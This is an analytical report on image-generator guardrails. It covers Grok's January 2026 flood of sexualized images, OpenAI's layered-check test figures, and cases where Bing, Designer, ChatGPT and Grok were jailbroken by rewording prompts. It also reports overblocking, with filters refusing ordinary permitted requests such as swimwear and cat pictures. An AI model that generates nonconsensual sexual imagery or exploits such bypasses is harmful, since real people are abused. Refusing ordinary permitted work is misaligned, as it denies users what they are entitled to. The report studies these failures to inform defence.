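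The best-known estimate, about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from December 29 to January 8. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the center counted 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized and applied that share to a total of 4.6 million images.

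With a sample that large, chance could hardly have moved the result by more than a percentage point. The definition matters more, because it included people in swimwear and, as Conger and colleagues describe it, didn't depend on whether anyone had consented. The 3 million therefore isn't a count of nonconsensual images. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) similarly found that 53% of a separate collection of more than 20,000 images contained people in minimal attire.

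The figure for children is less precise. The center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty. Even the low end of that range is a disastrous failure. Writers have since treated the estimate as a count. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) states that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is more than the sample can establish.

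The first admission of fault was a post about "lapses in safeguards" from Grok's own account, so it's unclear whether anyone at xAI wrote it. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted the post on January 3.

About a week into January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell considerably, although Futurism pointed out that subscribers could still undress people. Reactance can't fully explain this pattern. The restriction may have made some users more determined, but overall output still fell, and the earlier surge had followed an invitation from X's owner rather than a new prohibition.

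On January 14, X went further and announced that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still drew women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people. Siddiqui and colleagues wrote that the new block applied only where such images are illegal, and found that American users could still make them in the app.

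Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors, and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. He added that there may be times when "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts does something unexpected", which xAI would fix immediately. Microsoft gave a similar explanation for Tay, but it is less convincing here because users had mostly asked, in public and in plain words, for something Grok had been doing for months.

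Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America instead blamed "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at xAI. Winters (2026), in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, has strong evidence that the result was foreseeable, since his organization had predicted it in writing. It is harder to judge whether the choices were purposeful. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, xAI had deliberately loosened its rules on sexual material to attract users, but that doesn't establish that it wanted pictures of real people without their consent.

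The episode didn't obviously hurt the product. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from January 1 to 19 than in the same period of December. The controversy may not have caused all of that rise, but a company that gains users while people test its guardrails has less reason to prepare for the tests. xAI did advertise new safety jobs after the scandal.

### How much could anyone have predicted?

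After a failure, it's easy to find a warning that fits, and few people look for warnings about failures that never happened. The accounts of internal warnings at X have this weakness, because the sources described them after the scandal. The August letter is better evidence because it is dated four and a half months before the surge, and anyone can compare its wording with what happened.

The groups correctly predicted that there would be a great many sexualized pictures of real people, and which decision would lead to them. They expected the trouble to come from the Spicy video setting in a separate app, but it came from still pictures in public replies on X. They also didn't predict that bikinis would be the usual request, or that Musk would set off the rush with a picture of himself.

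Some later requests would have been even harder to foresee. By January 7, according to Futurism's timeline, users were asking Grok to put women in swastika bikinis, and one of the women was a Jewish Holocaust survivor. A developer could easily have predicted that users would try both Nazi symbols and sexualized photographs, but few would have thought to test the two together.

A list of sensitive subjects is least useful for anticipating strange outputs that nobody was trying to get, such as the people among DALL·E 3's potato kings or the race label on DALL·E 2's stick figure. A developer could have predicted that adding descriptions of people to prompts would sometimes go wrong, but would probably have found those particular errors only by looking at a lot of pictures.

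## How often do current guardrails fail under deliberate testing?

In OpenAI's 2026 tests, roughly 1% of the prompts written to provoke forbidden images produced one that passed every check. Other published failure rates for image generators range from almost zero to about three-quarters, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the testers counted. OpenAI published enough numbers to work out how its checks combine.

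### Two layers and 27 misses

In April 2026, OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with 3,112 hostile prompts covering all the kinds of content it tracks, such as violence and sexual content. In standard mode, an AI grader judged that 685 of the resulting images (22.0%) violated policy. OpenAI then scored two guardrail layers separately on those 685 images. The layer that reviews images caught 598 (87.3%), and the layer that reviews prompts caught 529 (77.2%). Together they caught 658 and missed 27.

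The rest of the breakdown comes from subtraction. The bracketed numbers in the table show how many images would fall in each cell if the two layers' mistakes were independent, meaning that a miss by one made a miss by the other no more or less likely.

| | Prompt layer caught it | Prompt layer missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image layer caught it | 469 (462) | 129 (136) | 598 |
| Image layer missed it | 60 (67) | 27 (20) | 87 |
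| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The image layer missed 87 of 685 images (12.7%), and the prompt layer missed 156 (22.8%). If the layers failed independently, both would miss 12.7% × 22.8% = 2.9% of the images, or about 20. Both missed 27, about a third more.

The excess suggests that the layers have some blind spots in common. The prompt layer missed 31% of the images that the image layer missed, compared with 22% of those that the image layer caught. Suppose an extremist group adopts a new symbol missing from both layers' training data. The prompt layer won't recognize its name and the image layer won't recognize its shape, so two layers are no better than one. A third layer trained on the same examples wouldn't help either.

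Layers can also share blind spots because some subjects are harder to judge than others. If both layers are good at spotting nudity but poor at spotting diagrams that would help someone commit fraud, their misses will be concentrated among those diagrams.

The overlap in this test was modest, though. The 27 images that got through were seven more than expected if the layers were independent, but far fewer than the 87 that would have got through if the prompt layer had missed everything the image layer missed. Even with independent layers, chance would produce a gap of this size roughly one time in 15 or 20.

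With only the image layer, 2.8% of all 3,112 images would have been violations that reached the user. Adding the prompt layer reduced this to 0.87%.

That last figure is uncertain because it rests on only 27 images. Chance alone could easily have made it anything from about 0.6% to 1.3%. The published results also leave out the 2,427 images that the grader considered acceptable, so they don't show how many of those the layers would have blocked by mistake, and a system that blocked every image would have scored 100%.

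### Thinking mode drew fewer forbidden images, but as many got through

Thinking mode is trained to turn violating requests into safe pictures. When OpenAI ran the same prompts through it, it produced so few violating images that the company had to run the prompts again to collect enough to measure the layers. The second column of the table therefore starts from a larger total.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
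|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Image layer caught | 598 (87.3% of violating images) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Prompt layer caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| At least one layer caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both layers missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Misses as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Thinking mode produced violating images less than a third as often, but the layers missed about three times as large a share of them, so the final rate was almost unchanged. If the layers had still missed only 3.9%, about 18 violating images would have got through in thinking mode, for a final rate of 0.26%.

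The most likely explanation is that safe transformation works best on the requests that are easiest to recognize. A prompt that openly asks for gore gives the model plenty of reason to draw something milder. A prompt that hides its purpose is more likely to get past the prompt layer and to produce a violating picture, because the model has less reason to change the request. The fall in the prompt layer's score from 77.2% to 47.8% fits this explanation well because OpenAI used the same set of prompts in both modes. Thinking mode may also have reworked the requests into text that was harder for the prompt layer to judge.

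The change came mostly from each layer doing worse on the harder images that were left. Blind spots common to the two layers explain very little of it. If the layers had failed independently at thinking mode's miss rates, both would have missed about 56 images, and they actually missed 58.

The training still has some value as a backup. If the image layer had failed completely, the prompt layer alone would have let through 5.0% of all images in standard mode and 3.5% in thinking mode. If the prompt layer had failed instead, the rates would have been 2.8% and 1.5%. Thinking mode would therefore be safer if either layer failed, even though this test found no real difference between the modes when both layers worked.

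### Images 2.5, category by category

In September, OpenAI published a similar test of Sunburst and Flare, the two models behind ChatGPT Images 2.5, and ran Images 2.0 on the same prompts for comparison. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of hostile prompts that led to an unsafe picture the user would have seen. The last column shows how often the checks stopped Sunburst from showing any picture.

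| Category | Unsafe shown, Images 2.0 | Unsafe shown, Sunburst | Unsafe shown, Flare | Blocked, Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 89.1% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 11.9% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 16.3% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 15.4% |
| Self-harm | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 22.3% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 9.2% |
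| Abuse | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 25.4% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 10.2% |
| Other | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 23.9% |
| All prompts | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 21.9% |

The "Other" group includes religious figures, religious satire, fake compromising pictures of real people, and attempts to persuade the system to ignore its rules.

Sunburst's overall rate is a third lower than Images 2.0's, and its rate for sexual content is three-quarters lower. But none of the differences in unsafe images shown was statistically significant for either model.

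The reason is that failures were rare. OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which compares two models on the same prompts and ignores every prompt where both had the same result. If the models are equally safe, each remaining prompt is equally likely to count against either one. With five such prompts, all in favor of the new model, the chance of a result this lopsided in either direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. To get below the threshold, the new model would need at least six prompts in its favor, even with none against it.

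OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts in each category. The extremism percentages would fit a set of 39 prompts, in which case the drop from 2.56% to zero reflects one unsafe image. The sexual content percentages would fit a set of 193, with four unsafe images from Images 2.0 and one from Sunburst. Multiples of those numbers would fit too. If the sets had only 39 and 193 prompts, neither improvement could have been statistically significant.

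The overall comparison used more prompts, but the same problem applies. Suppose there were 2,000 prompts, the old model (Images 2.0) failed on 33, the new one (Sunburst) failed on 22, and both failed on five of the same prompts. Then only the old model failed on 28 prompts, and only the new one failed on 17. If the models were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven.

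So the results are compatible with a real improvement or with none. For wrongdoing, they don't show an improvement, since both new models did slightly worse than the old one, although those differences weren't significant either.

OpenAI did find significant changes in how the models reached a safe result. The share of prompts that ended in a safe picture rose from 75.2% with Images 2.0 to 77.0% with Sunburst and 79.4% with Flare, and the share blocked fell. For hate prompts, the share that ended in a safe picture rose from 82.7% to 87.7% with Sunburst and 89.5% with Flare. OpenAI did not adjust for the number of comparisons, so one or two of the significant results may be due to chance.

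The categories also differ in whether the generator or the checks prevent most violating pictures. Only 10.4% of the sexual prompts led Sunburst to a safe picture, and the checks stopped nearly all the rest. If every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced a violating picture, the checks let through about one in 170 violating pictures for sexual prompts and more than one in five for wrongdoing. Nudity is visible in the picture, but a picture of a lock or a bank form is harmful only if it would help someone commit a crime, which is much harder for a check to judge. The low overall failure rate therefore obscures how often the checks miss violating pictures in the wrongdoing category, because the generator usually responds to those prompts with a safe picture.

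In April, a bioweapons expert found that a few pictures from Images 2.0, such as infographics, were accurate enough that they could help a novice with a harmful task. OpenAI built a separate set of 772 images to test its safety model on this biological risk. The company reported that the model performed about as well as its text-based counterparts, but gave no percentages.

### The models that came next

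The September percentages are for Images 2.5, which was OpenAI's newest version for only two months. On November 4, OpenAI released Images 2.6, with faster generation, finer control over edits, and animated pictures. New features can raise or lower the percentages. With an animation, for example, an output check has to review many frames instead of one picture. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of its safety reports, lists a system card for Images 2.6 that covers safety evaluations and safeguards.

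Google's newest card for a dedicated image model, Nano Banana 2.1, is dated October 6, 2026 in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. An earlier card from February, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, describes a range of evaluations and red-teaming that helped to improve the model and inform decisions. This shows that Google looked for faults, but outsiders need counts like OpenAI's to judge how many remained.

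### A hundred tries

Even with a failure rate of about 1%, repeated attempts are likely to get past the guardrails eventually. If attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts at Sunburst's overall failure rate of 1.09% is 1 − 0.9891¹⁰⁰, or about 67%.

| Chance per try | At least one success in 10 tries | At least one success in 100 tries | Tries for an even chance |
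|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% (Sunburst, hate) | 4% | 30% | 193 |
| 1.09% (Sunburst, all prompts) | 10% | 67% | 64 |
| 2.86% (Sunburst, wrongdoing) | 25% | 95% | 24 |

According to OpenAI, the Flare model in Images 2.6 can make a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds. At that speed, a user could make 100 attempts in a row in about ten minutes, if nothing else limited them.

Real tries aren't independent, however, and the formula can be badly wrong in both directions.

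Someone who picks one hostile prompt at random from OpenAI's set and sends it 100 times has at most a 67% chance of success, and the chance is that high only if every prompt is equally likely to work. The 1.09% is an average over prompts with different chances, so the 67% estimate is too pessimistic. Suppose nine prompts in ten never work and the tenth works 10.9% of the time. The average is still 1.09%, but only about 10% of users will have succeeded after 100 tries, because the other 90% picked a prompt that never works.

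OpenAI's repeated runs in thinking mode could show how unevenly failures are spread across prompts, but the published table pools all 6,944 images. If the same few prompts got past the guardrails every time, resending the others would be nearly useless.

The formula underestimates the chance of success for a user who learns from earlier attempts. Such a user can build on wording that produced a nearly forbidden picture and drop wording that didn't help, so each try raises the chance that the next will succeed. Once an attempt succeeds, small variations on it will probably succeed too, because the checks that missed the first picture are likely to miss similar ones.

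The developer can also end a series of attempts early by suspending the account, or change a filter partway through, which makes the early results a poor guide to the later ones.

Dependence between tries doesn't change the expected total. If users sent 10,000 prompts like the ones in OpenAI's test, Sunburst would show about 109 unsafe pictures on average, whether they were spread across 109 people or all went to one. Dependence matters mainly for predicting how often a single determined person will succeed.

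### One test, four rates

OpenAI reported that Images 2.0 showed unsafe pictures for 0.87% of prompts in April and 1.64% in September. If the two sets of prompts were about the same size, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 100. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The September prompts may have been harder, or the company may have changed the grader or the policy.

Sunburst appeared to be better than Images 2.0 when OpenAI tested both on the same prompts, but comparing the April figure for Images 2.0 with the September figure for Sunburst would make the newer model look worse. OpenAI's two measurements of one model differed by more than the improvement it measured between the two models, so rates from different sets of prompts are a poor guide to progress.

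What the tester counts matters even more. The April test of standard mode can produce four quite different numbers, all of them correct.

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Violating images that the generator draws, before any check | 685 of 3,112 | 22.0% |
| Violating images that get past the prompt layer | 156 of 3,112 | 5.0% |
| Violating images that both layers miss, as a share of violating images | 27 of 685 | 3.9% |
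| Violating images that both layers miss, as a share of all images | 27 of 3,112 | 0.87% |

A researcher who downloads a model and runs it without filters measures roughly the first rate, or roughly the second if they add only a text filter. A headline writer could call any of the four the failure rate, though the largest is 25 times the smallest.

Differences in the number of tries per prompt widen the range of failure rates further. If a test generates ten images per prompt and counts a failure when any one of them gets past the guardrails, a rate of 1.09% per image could become as much as 10% per prompt.

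OpenAI's April grader judged each image ten times to decide whether it violated the policy and went by the consensus, but the company doesn't say whether this meant a majority or all ten. If the grader would call a borderline picture violating 80% of the time, the chance of at least six such judgments in ten is about 97%, but the chance of all ten is only 11%. Requiring all ten would therefore leave most such pictures out of the 685.

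A grader can also miss the same images as the checks it evaluates. If OpenAI's grader overlooked 5% of the violating images, there would have been about 36 more than the 685 it counted. If both layers also missed all 36, 63 violating images would have got through, and the final rate would be 2.0%, more than double the published one.

Wrongly flagging harmless images matters most when real violations are rare. If 30 of 3,000 images violate the policy, and a judge catches all of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones, it will report about 89 violations, a rate of 3% instead of the true 1%. The same error rate would hardly change the result of a test in which half the images were violations, so a judge that is good enough for testing a weakly guarded model can give misleading results for a well-guarded one.

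Human review reduces some of these errors, but it is slow, so tests that rely on it tend to be small. *Safety Evaluation of Google’s Gemini Nano Banana Image Model* reports that Google's generator frequently produced unsafe content, based on eight cases and 24 attempts that yielded 21 images. Two people classified each image as safe, suggestive or explicit. If seven images had been unsafe, for example, the failure rate would have been 33% of images, 29% of attempts, or as much as 88% of cases if each image came from a different case. Counting only explicit images could change all three rates. A test this small can reveal a serious fault, but it can't distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 5%.

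Published failure rates also go out of date as developers replace their models. Much of the research on commercial image generators used DALL·E 3, which OpenAI scheduled for retirement on May 12, 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). Results for DALL·E 3 don't carry over to a successor with a different design and checks.

This helps explain why one study in April 2026 could report success rates of up to 74.47% for plain-language attempts while OpenAI reported less than 1% the same month. *RISE*, a September study by Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) from the company White Circle, reached human-checked success rates of at most 13% on leading models, while earlier methods fell to near zero. Even 13% can be consistent with OpenAI's figure of less than 1%, because OpenAI measured the average result of a fixed list of prompts,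 and an attacker can abandon whatever fails.

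## What happens when developers block each trick as it appears?

When a way round a guardrail becomes public, the developer usually blocks the requests people have been sharing. In the best-documented cases, the block stopped those requests, but people soon found variations that worked. Wider blocks can stop more variations, but they also stop harmless requests.

### Why a narrow block leaves gaps

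Suppose the developer who forbids hats discovers that a popular prompt produces bowler hats. The quickest fix is to add "bowler" to a list of banned words. But a word list only matches spellings, so it would miss "derby", the American name for the same hat, and block a picture of a cricket bowler.

Microsoft's Bing Image Creator had a similar problem in September 2023. 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* reports that the tool blocked "Julius Caesar", even in a prompt about petting a cat, but drew a Roman leader for "Caesar". It also blocked "Marcus Aurelius" but allowed Caligula and Nero, whose histories are much more violent. Microsoft explained that it might block prompts that could be harmful even if they didn't look harmful.

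A trained classifier does better than a word list because it learns which requests resemble each other. If its training examples included enough prompts for bowler hats, it would probably recognize "derby" too. But it may not recognize a request unlike any of its examples.

*False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) shows how narrow that protection can be. The researchers asked image generators for harmless-looking pictures that made false claims, and tested six common defenses against these requests. Three defenses checked the prompt and three checked the picture, and they included a keyword filter, a classifier for sexual text, and checkers built on OpenAI's GPT-4o models. The defenses generally stopped few of the attempts. A classifier trained to spot nudity, for example, would not be expected to stop a convincing but false public notice. The researchers suggest that generators check a claim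 against reliable sources before drawing it, which would be a new kind of check rather than a longer list of things to block.

Commercial guardrails can also be sensitive to wording. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini the same editing instructions for hundreds of pictures. The system refused one harmful instruction every time but allowed another 33% of the time, although OpenAI's moderation tool gave both the same risk score. The researchers suspect that single words such as "inappropriate" triggered the refusals.

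Word lists and classifiers don't change what the image model can draw. The hat developer's model can still draw a bowler, and any request that gets past the checks can produce one. The developer could retrain the model so that it can't draw hats, but *OVERT* points out that retraining is expensive and usually fixes only isolated problems.

### Bing Image Creator, October 2023

Microsoft upgraded Bing Image Creator to DALL·E 3 around the end of September 2023. 404 Media reported that within days, users were making pictures of cartoon characters carrying out the September 11 attacks. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) found that users of the forum 4chan were also making antisemitic propaganda with the tool. On one 4chan board, 254 posts included the tool's web address between October 1 and the article's publication on October 6.

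Bing had two guardrails against such pictures. It refused some prompts, apparently by matching them against a list of keywords, and checked the image once generation had started. Bellingcat found that the list blocked the best-known terms for Nazi crimes but often let more specialized ones through. The image check missed many of the resulting pictures, including some with swastikas.

Microsoft tightened the guardrails within about a week, and users began complaining that it had gone too far. "I wasn't even using it for weird stuff," wrote one Reddit user quoted in PetaPixel's *Bing DALL-E 3 Users Left Frustrated Because of ‘Microsoft’s Censorship’* (2023). Another reported being locked out after asking for a cat with a cowboy hat and boots.

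The best evidence of overblocking came from Bing's "surprise me" button, which chose a picture without a prompt from the user. Windows Central's *Bing Dall-E 3 image creation was great for a few days* reports that Bing blocked roughly 30% of its own suggestions. The button may have been suggesting forbidden pictures, but it seems more likely that the filter was rejecting allowed ones. On October 11, the Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin said the company was improving the moderation system, according to Windows Central's *Bing Image Creator's biggest flaw may soon be fixed by Microsoft*.

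Some of the overblocking lasted or came back. In December 2024, Windows Latest (2024) found that Bing restricted phrases such as "short black hair", which the system could have classified as a reference to race.

It's less clear how well the October changes stopped people who wanted forbidden pictures. An April 2024 opinion piece in The Spectator claimed that users worked harder to get round the restrictions as Microsoft added more. That's plausible, but the writer gave no figures and put the episode in the wrong month.

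### Microsoft Designer, January 2024

In January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift spread on X. One post got more than 45 million views in about 17 hours. 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members recommended Designer, another Microsoft image generator, and shared ways round its filters. Microsoft changed Designer, although it said it had found no evidence that the tool produced the images, according to Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole*.

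Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* reports that Microsoft blocked the relevant keywords within a few hours of the story gaining attention. The company also said it had strengthened its filtering of text prompts, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*. When 404 Media published *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* the following Monday, the wordings its reporters knew about no longer worked.

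However, 4chan users said they had already found other tricks. Nobody appears to have checked this, and they are not a reliable source. The Telegram channel also kept sharing AI-generated images of real people made with other tools, according to CJR's *Taylor Swift deepfakes could be the tip of an AI-generated iceberg* (2024).

X blocked searches for Swift's name, but reporters found that a small change of spelling got round the block.

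Microsoft added more blocks in March, this time to its assistant Copilot. An employee, Shane Jones, had warned the company in December that Copilot could produce violent and sexualized pictures, and later wrote to the Federal Trade Commission. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reports that Copilot then refused prompts such as "pro choice" and "pro life", which had reportedly produced some of the disturbing pictures.

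The new blocks were both too broad and too narrow. They stopped people on both sides of the abortion debate from making ordinary posters, and Copilot's refusal message included the admission that "even safe content can be blocked by mistake". But CNBC could still get gory pictures of car crashes, and Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* reported that rephrasing a refused request could produce several images.

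### ChatGPT, January to June 2026

OpenAI had many more layers of protection in 2026 than Microsoft had in 2023, but blocking one method at a time had much the same result. On January 1, Mindgard, a British company that red-teams AI systems, got ChatGPT to produce sexualized pictures of invented and real people. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) records that the company told OpenAI on January 28 and published its finding on February 19. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Mindgard then changed its prompt and still got concerning pictures, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026).

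In May, Mindgard reported another method to OpenAI and received only an automated reply. The method produced gory and sexualized pictures, although the prompt asked for neither. According to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a republished BBC report from June 18, Mindgard believed that OpenAI had tried to block the prompt, but found the block easy to get round. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had added "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The researchers still got disturbing pictures with further small changes. Graphic Online published a redacted one that Mindgard had made after OpenAI's announcement.

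Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from publicity about faults. But the BBC saw some of the pictures, and OpenAI didn't dispute them.

The output check failed to catch these pictures, which it should have done even though the prompt looked innocent. This is consistent with OpenAI's low average failure rate in April, because an unusual prompt can work repeatedly without being in the company's test set. Nobody has published how often Mindgard's prompt worked, so it may have needed many tries.

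Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organization Humane Intelligence, told the BBC that this was "a game of cat and mouse", in which people find more sophisticated methods as the protections improve. Mindgard's small changes suggest that new methods don't always need to be more sophisticated.

### Grok, July 2026

OpenAI's safeguards did not cover other companies' products. In July, Mindgard found that the technique it had used on ChatGPT also worked on Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that Grok produced nude women and bloody body parts with little or no instruction, though the pictures looked more stylized than ChatGPT's.

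Axios tried the prompt, and Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed, and sent a video of the method working the weekend before. Both accounts could be true, because if the prompt worked one time in 20, ten attempts would all fail about 60% of the time. Grok's developer, which Axios calls SpaceXAI, might also have blocked the prompt between the two tests. The company didn't respond to Axios or announce a fix, so it's unclear from this case whether a fix worked.

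xAI had already promised to improve its safeguards after the sexualized images of January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit pictures were still on the platform. Hosting old pictures is a different failure from generating new ones, but both can hurt the women shown.

### What a narrow block achieves

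These cases make narrow blocks look worse than they are, because journalists rarely write about blocks that work and professional red-teamers try harder than most users.

Many people who misuse a generator only copy what others have posted. Suppose 100 people are using a shared prompt and five of them could invent a new one. Blocking the prompt stops all 100 at first, and 95 of them can't resume until one of the five shares a replacement. The Designer fix seems to have worked like this, at least for the wordings that 404 Media tested. A narrow block can therefore give a developer time to find out why the prompt worked, but it does little good if the developer just waits for the next report.

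### The cost of blocking widely

If developers tire of chasing variations and block everything that resembles the original request, even a small rate of wrongly blocked requests will affect many people, because allowed requests vastly outnumber forbidden ones.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is forbidden, and a filter catches 96% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. For a million requests, the numbers would be:

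| | Forbidden | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Blocked | 960 | 9,990 | 10,950 |
| Let through | 40 | 989,010 | 989,050 |

About 91% of the blocked requests (9,990 of 10,950) complied with the policy. The 96% matches the share of violating images that OpenAI's two layers caught in its April test of Images 2.0, but the other two rates are illustrative.

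If a share *f* of requests is forbidden, and the filter blocks a share *c* of those and a share *b* of the rest, the share of its blocks that are mistaken is *b*(1 − *f*) / [*b*(1 − *f*) + *cf*].

Catching more of the forbidden requests barely changes the share of blocks that are mistakes, which would still be about 91% if the filter caught all 1,000. Cutting the rate of wrongful blocks from 1% to 0.1% would reduce that share to 51%, as would a rise in forbidden requests to one in 100. A filter that looks accurate during a surge of abuse can therefore still be a nuisance to legitimate users in an ordinary week.

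Suppose the developer then broadens the filter until it catches 98% of forbidden requests but wrongly blocks 2% of allowed ones. It would stop 20 more forbidden requests and nearly 10,000 more allowed ones, or about 500 allowed requests for each extra forbidden one. A developer could reasonably accept that ratio to block sexual images of children, but it would be absurd for cartoon violence.

Mistaken blocks are more serious when they count against a user's account. By March 2024, Copilot was warning users that they could lose access after repeated violations. If a developer suspended accounts after three blocks and wrongly blocked 1% of allowed requests at random, about 58% of users would be suspended within 300 harmless requests. Real mistakes aren't random, though, so the suspensions would mostly affect people whose work resembles something forbidden, such as medical illustrators.

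### How often do image models refuse allowed requests?

In 2025, OVERT tested whether image generators refuse harmless prompts that sound risky. DALL·E 3 and FLUX1.1-Pro refused a prompt about using fireworks to destroy buildings in the video game Minecraft, but Google's Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 accepted it.

DALL·E 3 refused 88% of harmless prompts related to individuals' privacy through ChatGPT, but 7.5% through OpenAI's developer interface. Imagen 3 refused 36%, FLUX1.1-Pro 14.5%, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 none. The two results for DALL·E 3 suggest that most of its refusals came from the system around the image model.

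These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see. The researchers wrote prompts to provoke refusals, then sent each one eight times to another model, Chameleon-7B, and kept only those it refused often enough.

OVERT also found that the systems best at avoiding harmful pictures tended to refuse harmless prompts most often. The rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. That's a strong relationship, but safety improvements don't have to make a system worse for users. OpenAI's Images 2.5, for instance, blocked fewer hostile prompts than its predecessor without becoming measurably less safe.

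Rewriting the prompt before it reaches the image model can also reduce refusals. OVERT tested this and found that rewriting often changed what the user had asked for, so some prompts that would have been refused produced the wrong picture instead.

Yang and colleagues published measurements for image editing in November 2026. They paired each of 660 pictures, half safe and half unsafe, with nine instructions. Some instructions were neutral, such as improving the quality, while others asked the system to hide sensitive content or make the picture more harmful. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1 Mini, both of which now have successors.

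| Request | Blocked by Gemini | Blocked by GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral edit of a safe picture | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Hiding content in a safe picture | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Hiding content in an unsafe picture | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Neutral edit of an unsafe picture | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Harmful edit of any picture | 87.1% | 81.6% |

Across the first three rows, Gemini blocked 14.0% of these benign edits and GPT blocked 11.5%. Many of the safe pictures had themes close to a forbidden one, such as violence. With 200 ordinary pictures instead, Gemini's rate fell to 3.6%.

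The third and fourth rows are the most troubling. The systems would have refused a news editor who wanted to blur a victim's injuries nearly as often as someone who wanted to sharpen the same photograph. They also allowed more than one in eight of the harmful edits. The researchers recorded only whether a system returned a picture, so an allowed edit doesn't necessarily mean the picture was harmful. Still, these guardrails seem to have been too strict with some requests and too lenient with others, so making them stricter or looser overall wouldn't have solved the problem.

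People who sell clothes have made similar complaints. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread about that image model on Google's forum for AI developers, someone in the lingerie and sleepwear industry wrote that Google's safety filter had begun blocking ordinary product pictures. A swimwear designer couldn't generate bikinis and said the filter had even flagged a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. Another user couldn't generate videos of a woman in a dress with Google's Flow.

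The thread can't show how common these refusals are, but the complaints are specific, and several users described the same change. The first user asked Google to consider returning to the settings it used before January 20. That date was shortly after the Grok scandal and about a month after WIRED's report on bikini deepfakes made with Gemini, so Google may have been responding to one or both, though it hasn't confirmed this.

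### Should the rules be looser?

OpenAI had tried to move away from broad blocks well before these complaints, most notably in March 2025, when it replaced several blanket refusals with narrower rules.

The swimwear designer's complaint is a good argument for this approach. Bikinis are legal and ordinary, and a ban on them penalizes every designer for what some users do to photographs of real women. Refusals also send customers to other tools. One person in the thread recommended Qwen, a Chinese model that refused requests for swimwear and lingerie less often. If people who want forbidden pictures switch too, Google's filter inconveniences its own customers without preventing much harm. Platformer predicted in 2024 that free, open tools would soon make pictures even more realistic than the Swift images.

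A guardrail on a popular generator can still prevent a great deal of harm even when determined users can find an unguarded tool, because many people won't bother to look for one. The January surge happened on X, where making a sexualized picture took a single public reply.

There is also some evidence that companies aren't careful enough. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reran tests of election disinformation that they had first run in the spring on six image generators for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute. By October, only one company had made real safety improvements. This is worrying just before a national election, but it doesn't show that looser rules were the cause, since the companies might have kept their rules and enforced them badly.

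Competition could make matters worse. Malwarebytes cites a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit, which found that some AI companies' safety frameworks let them soften safeguards to match competitors. If one company loosens its rules to win back swimwear designers, others could use that to justify loosening theirs, including rules unrelated to swimwear.

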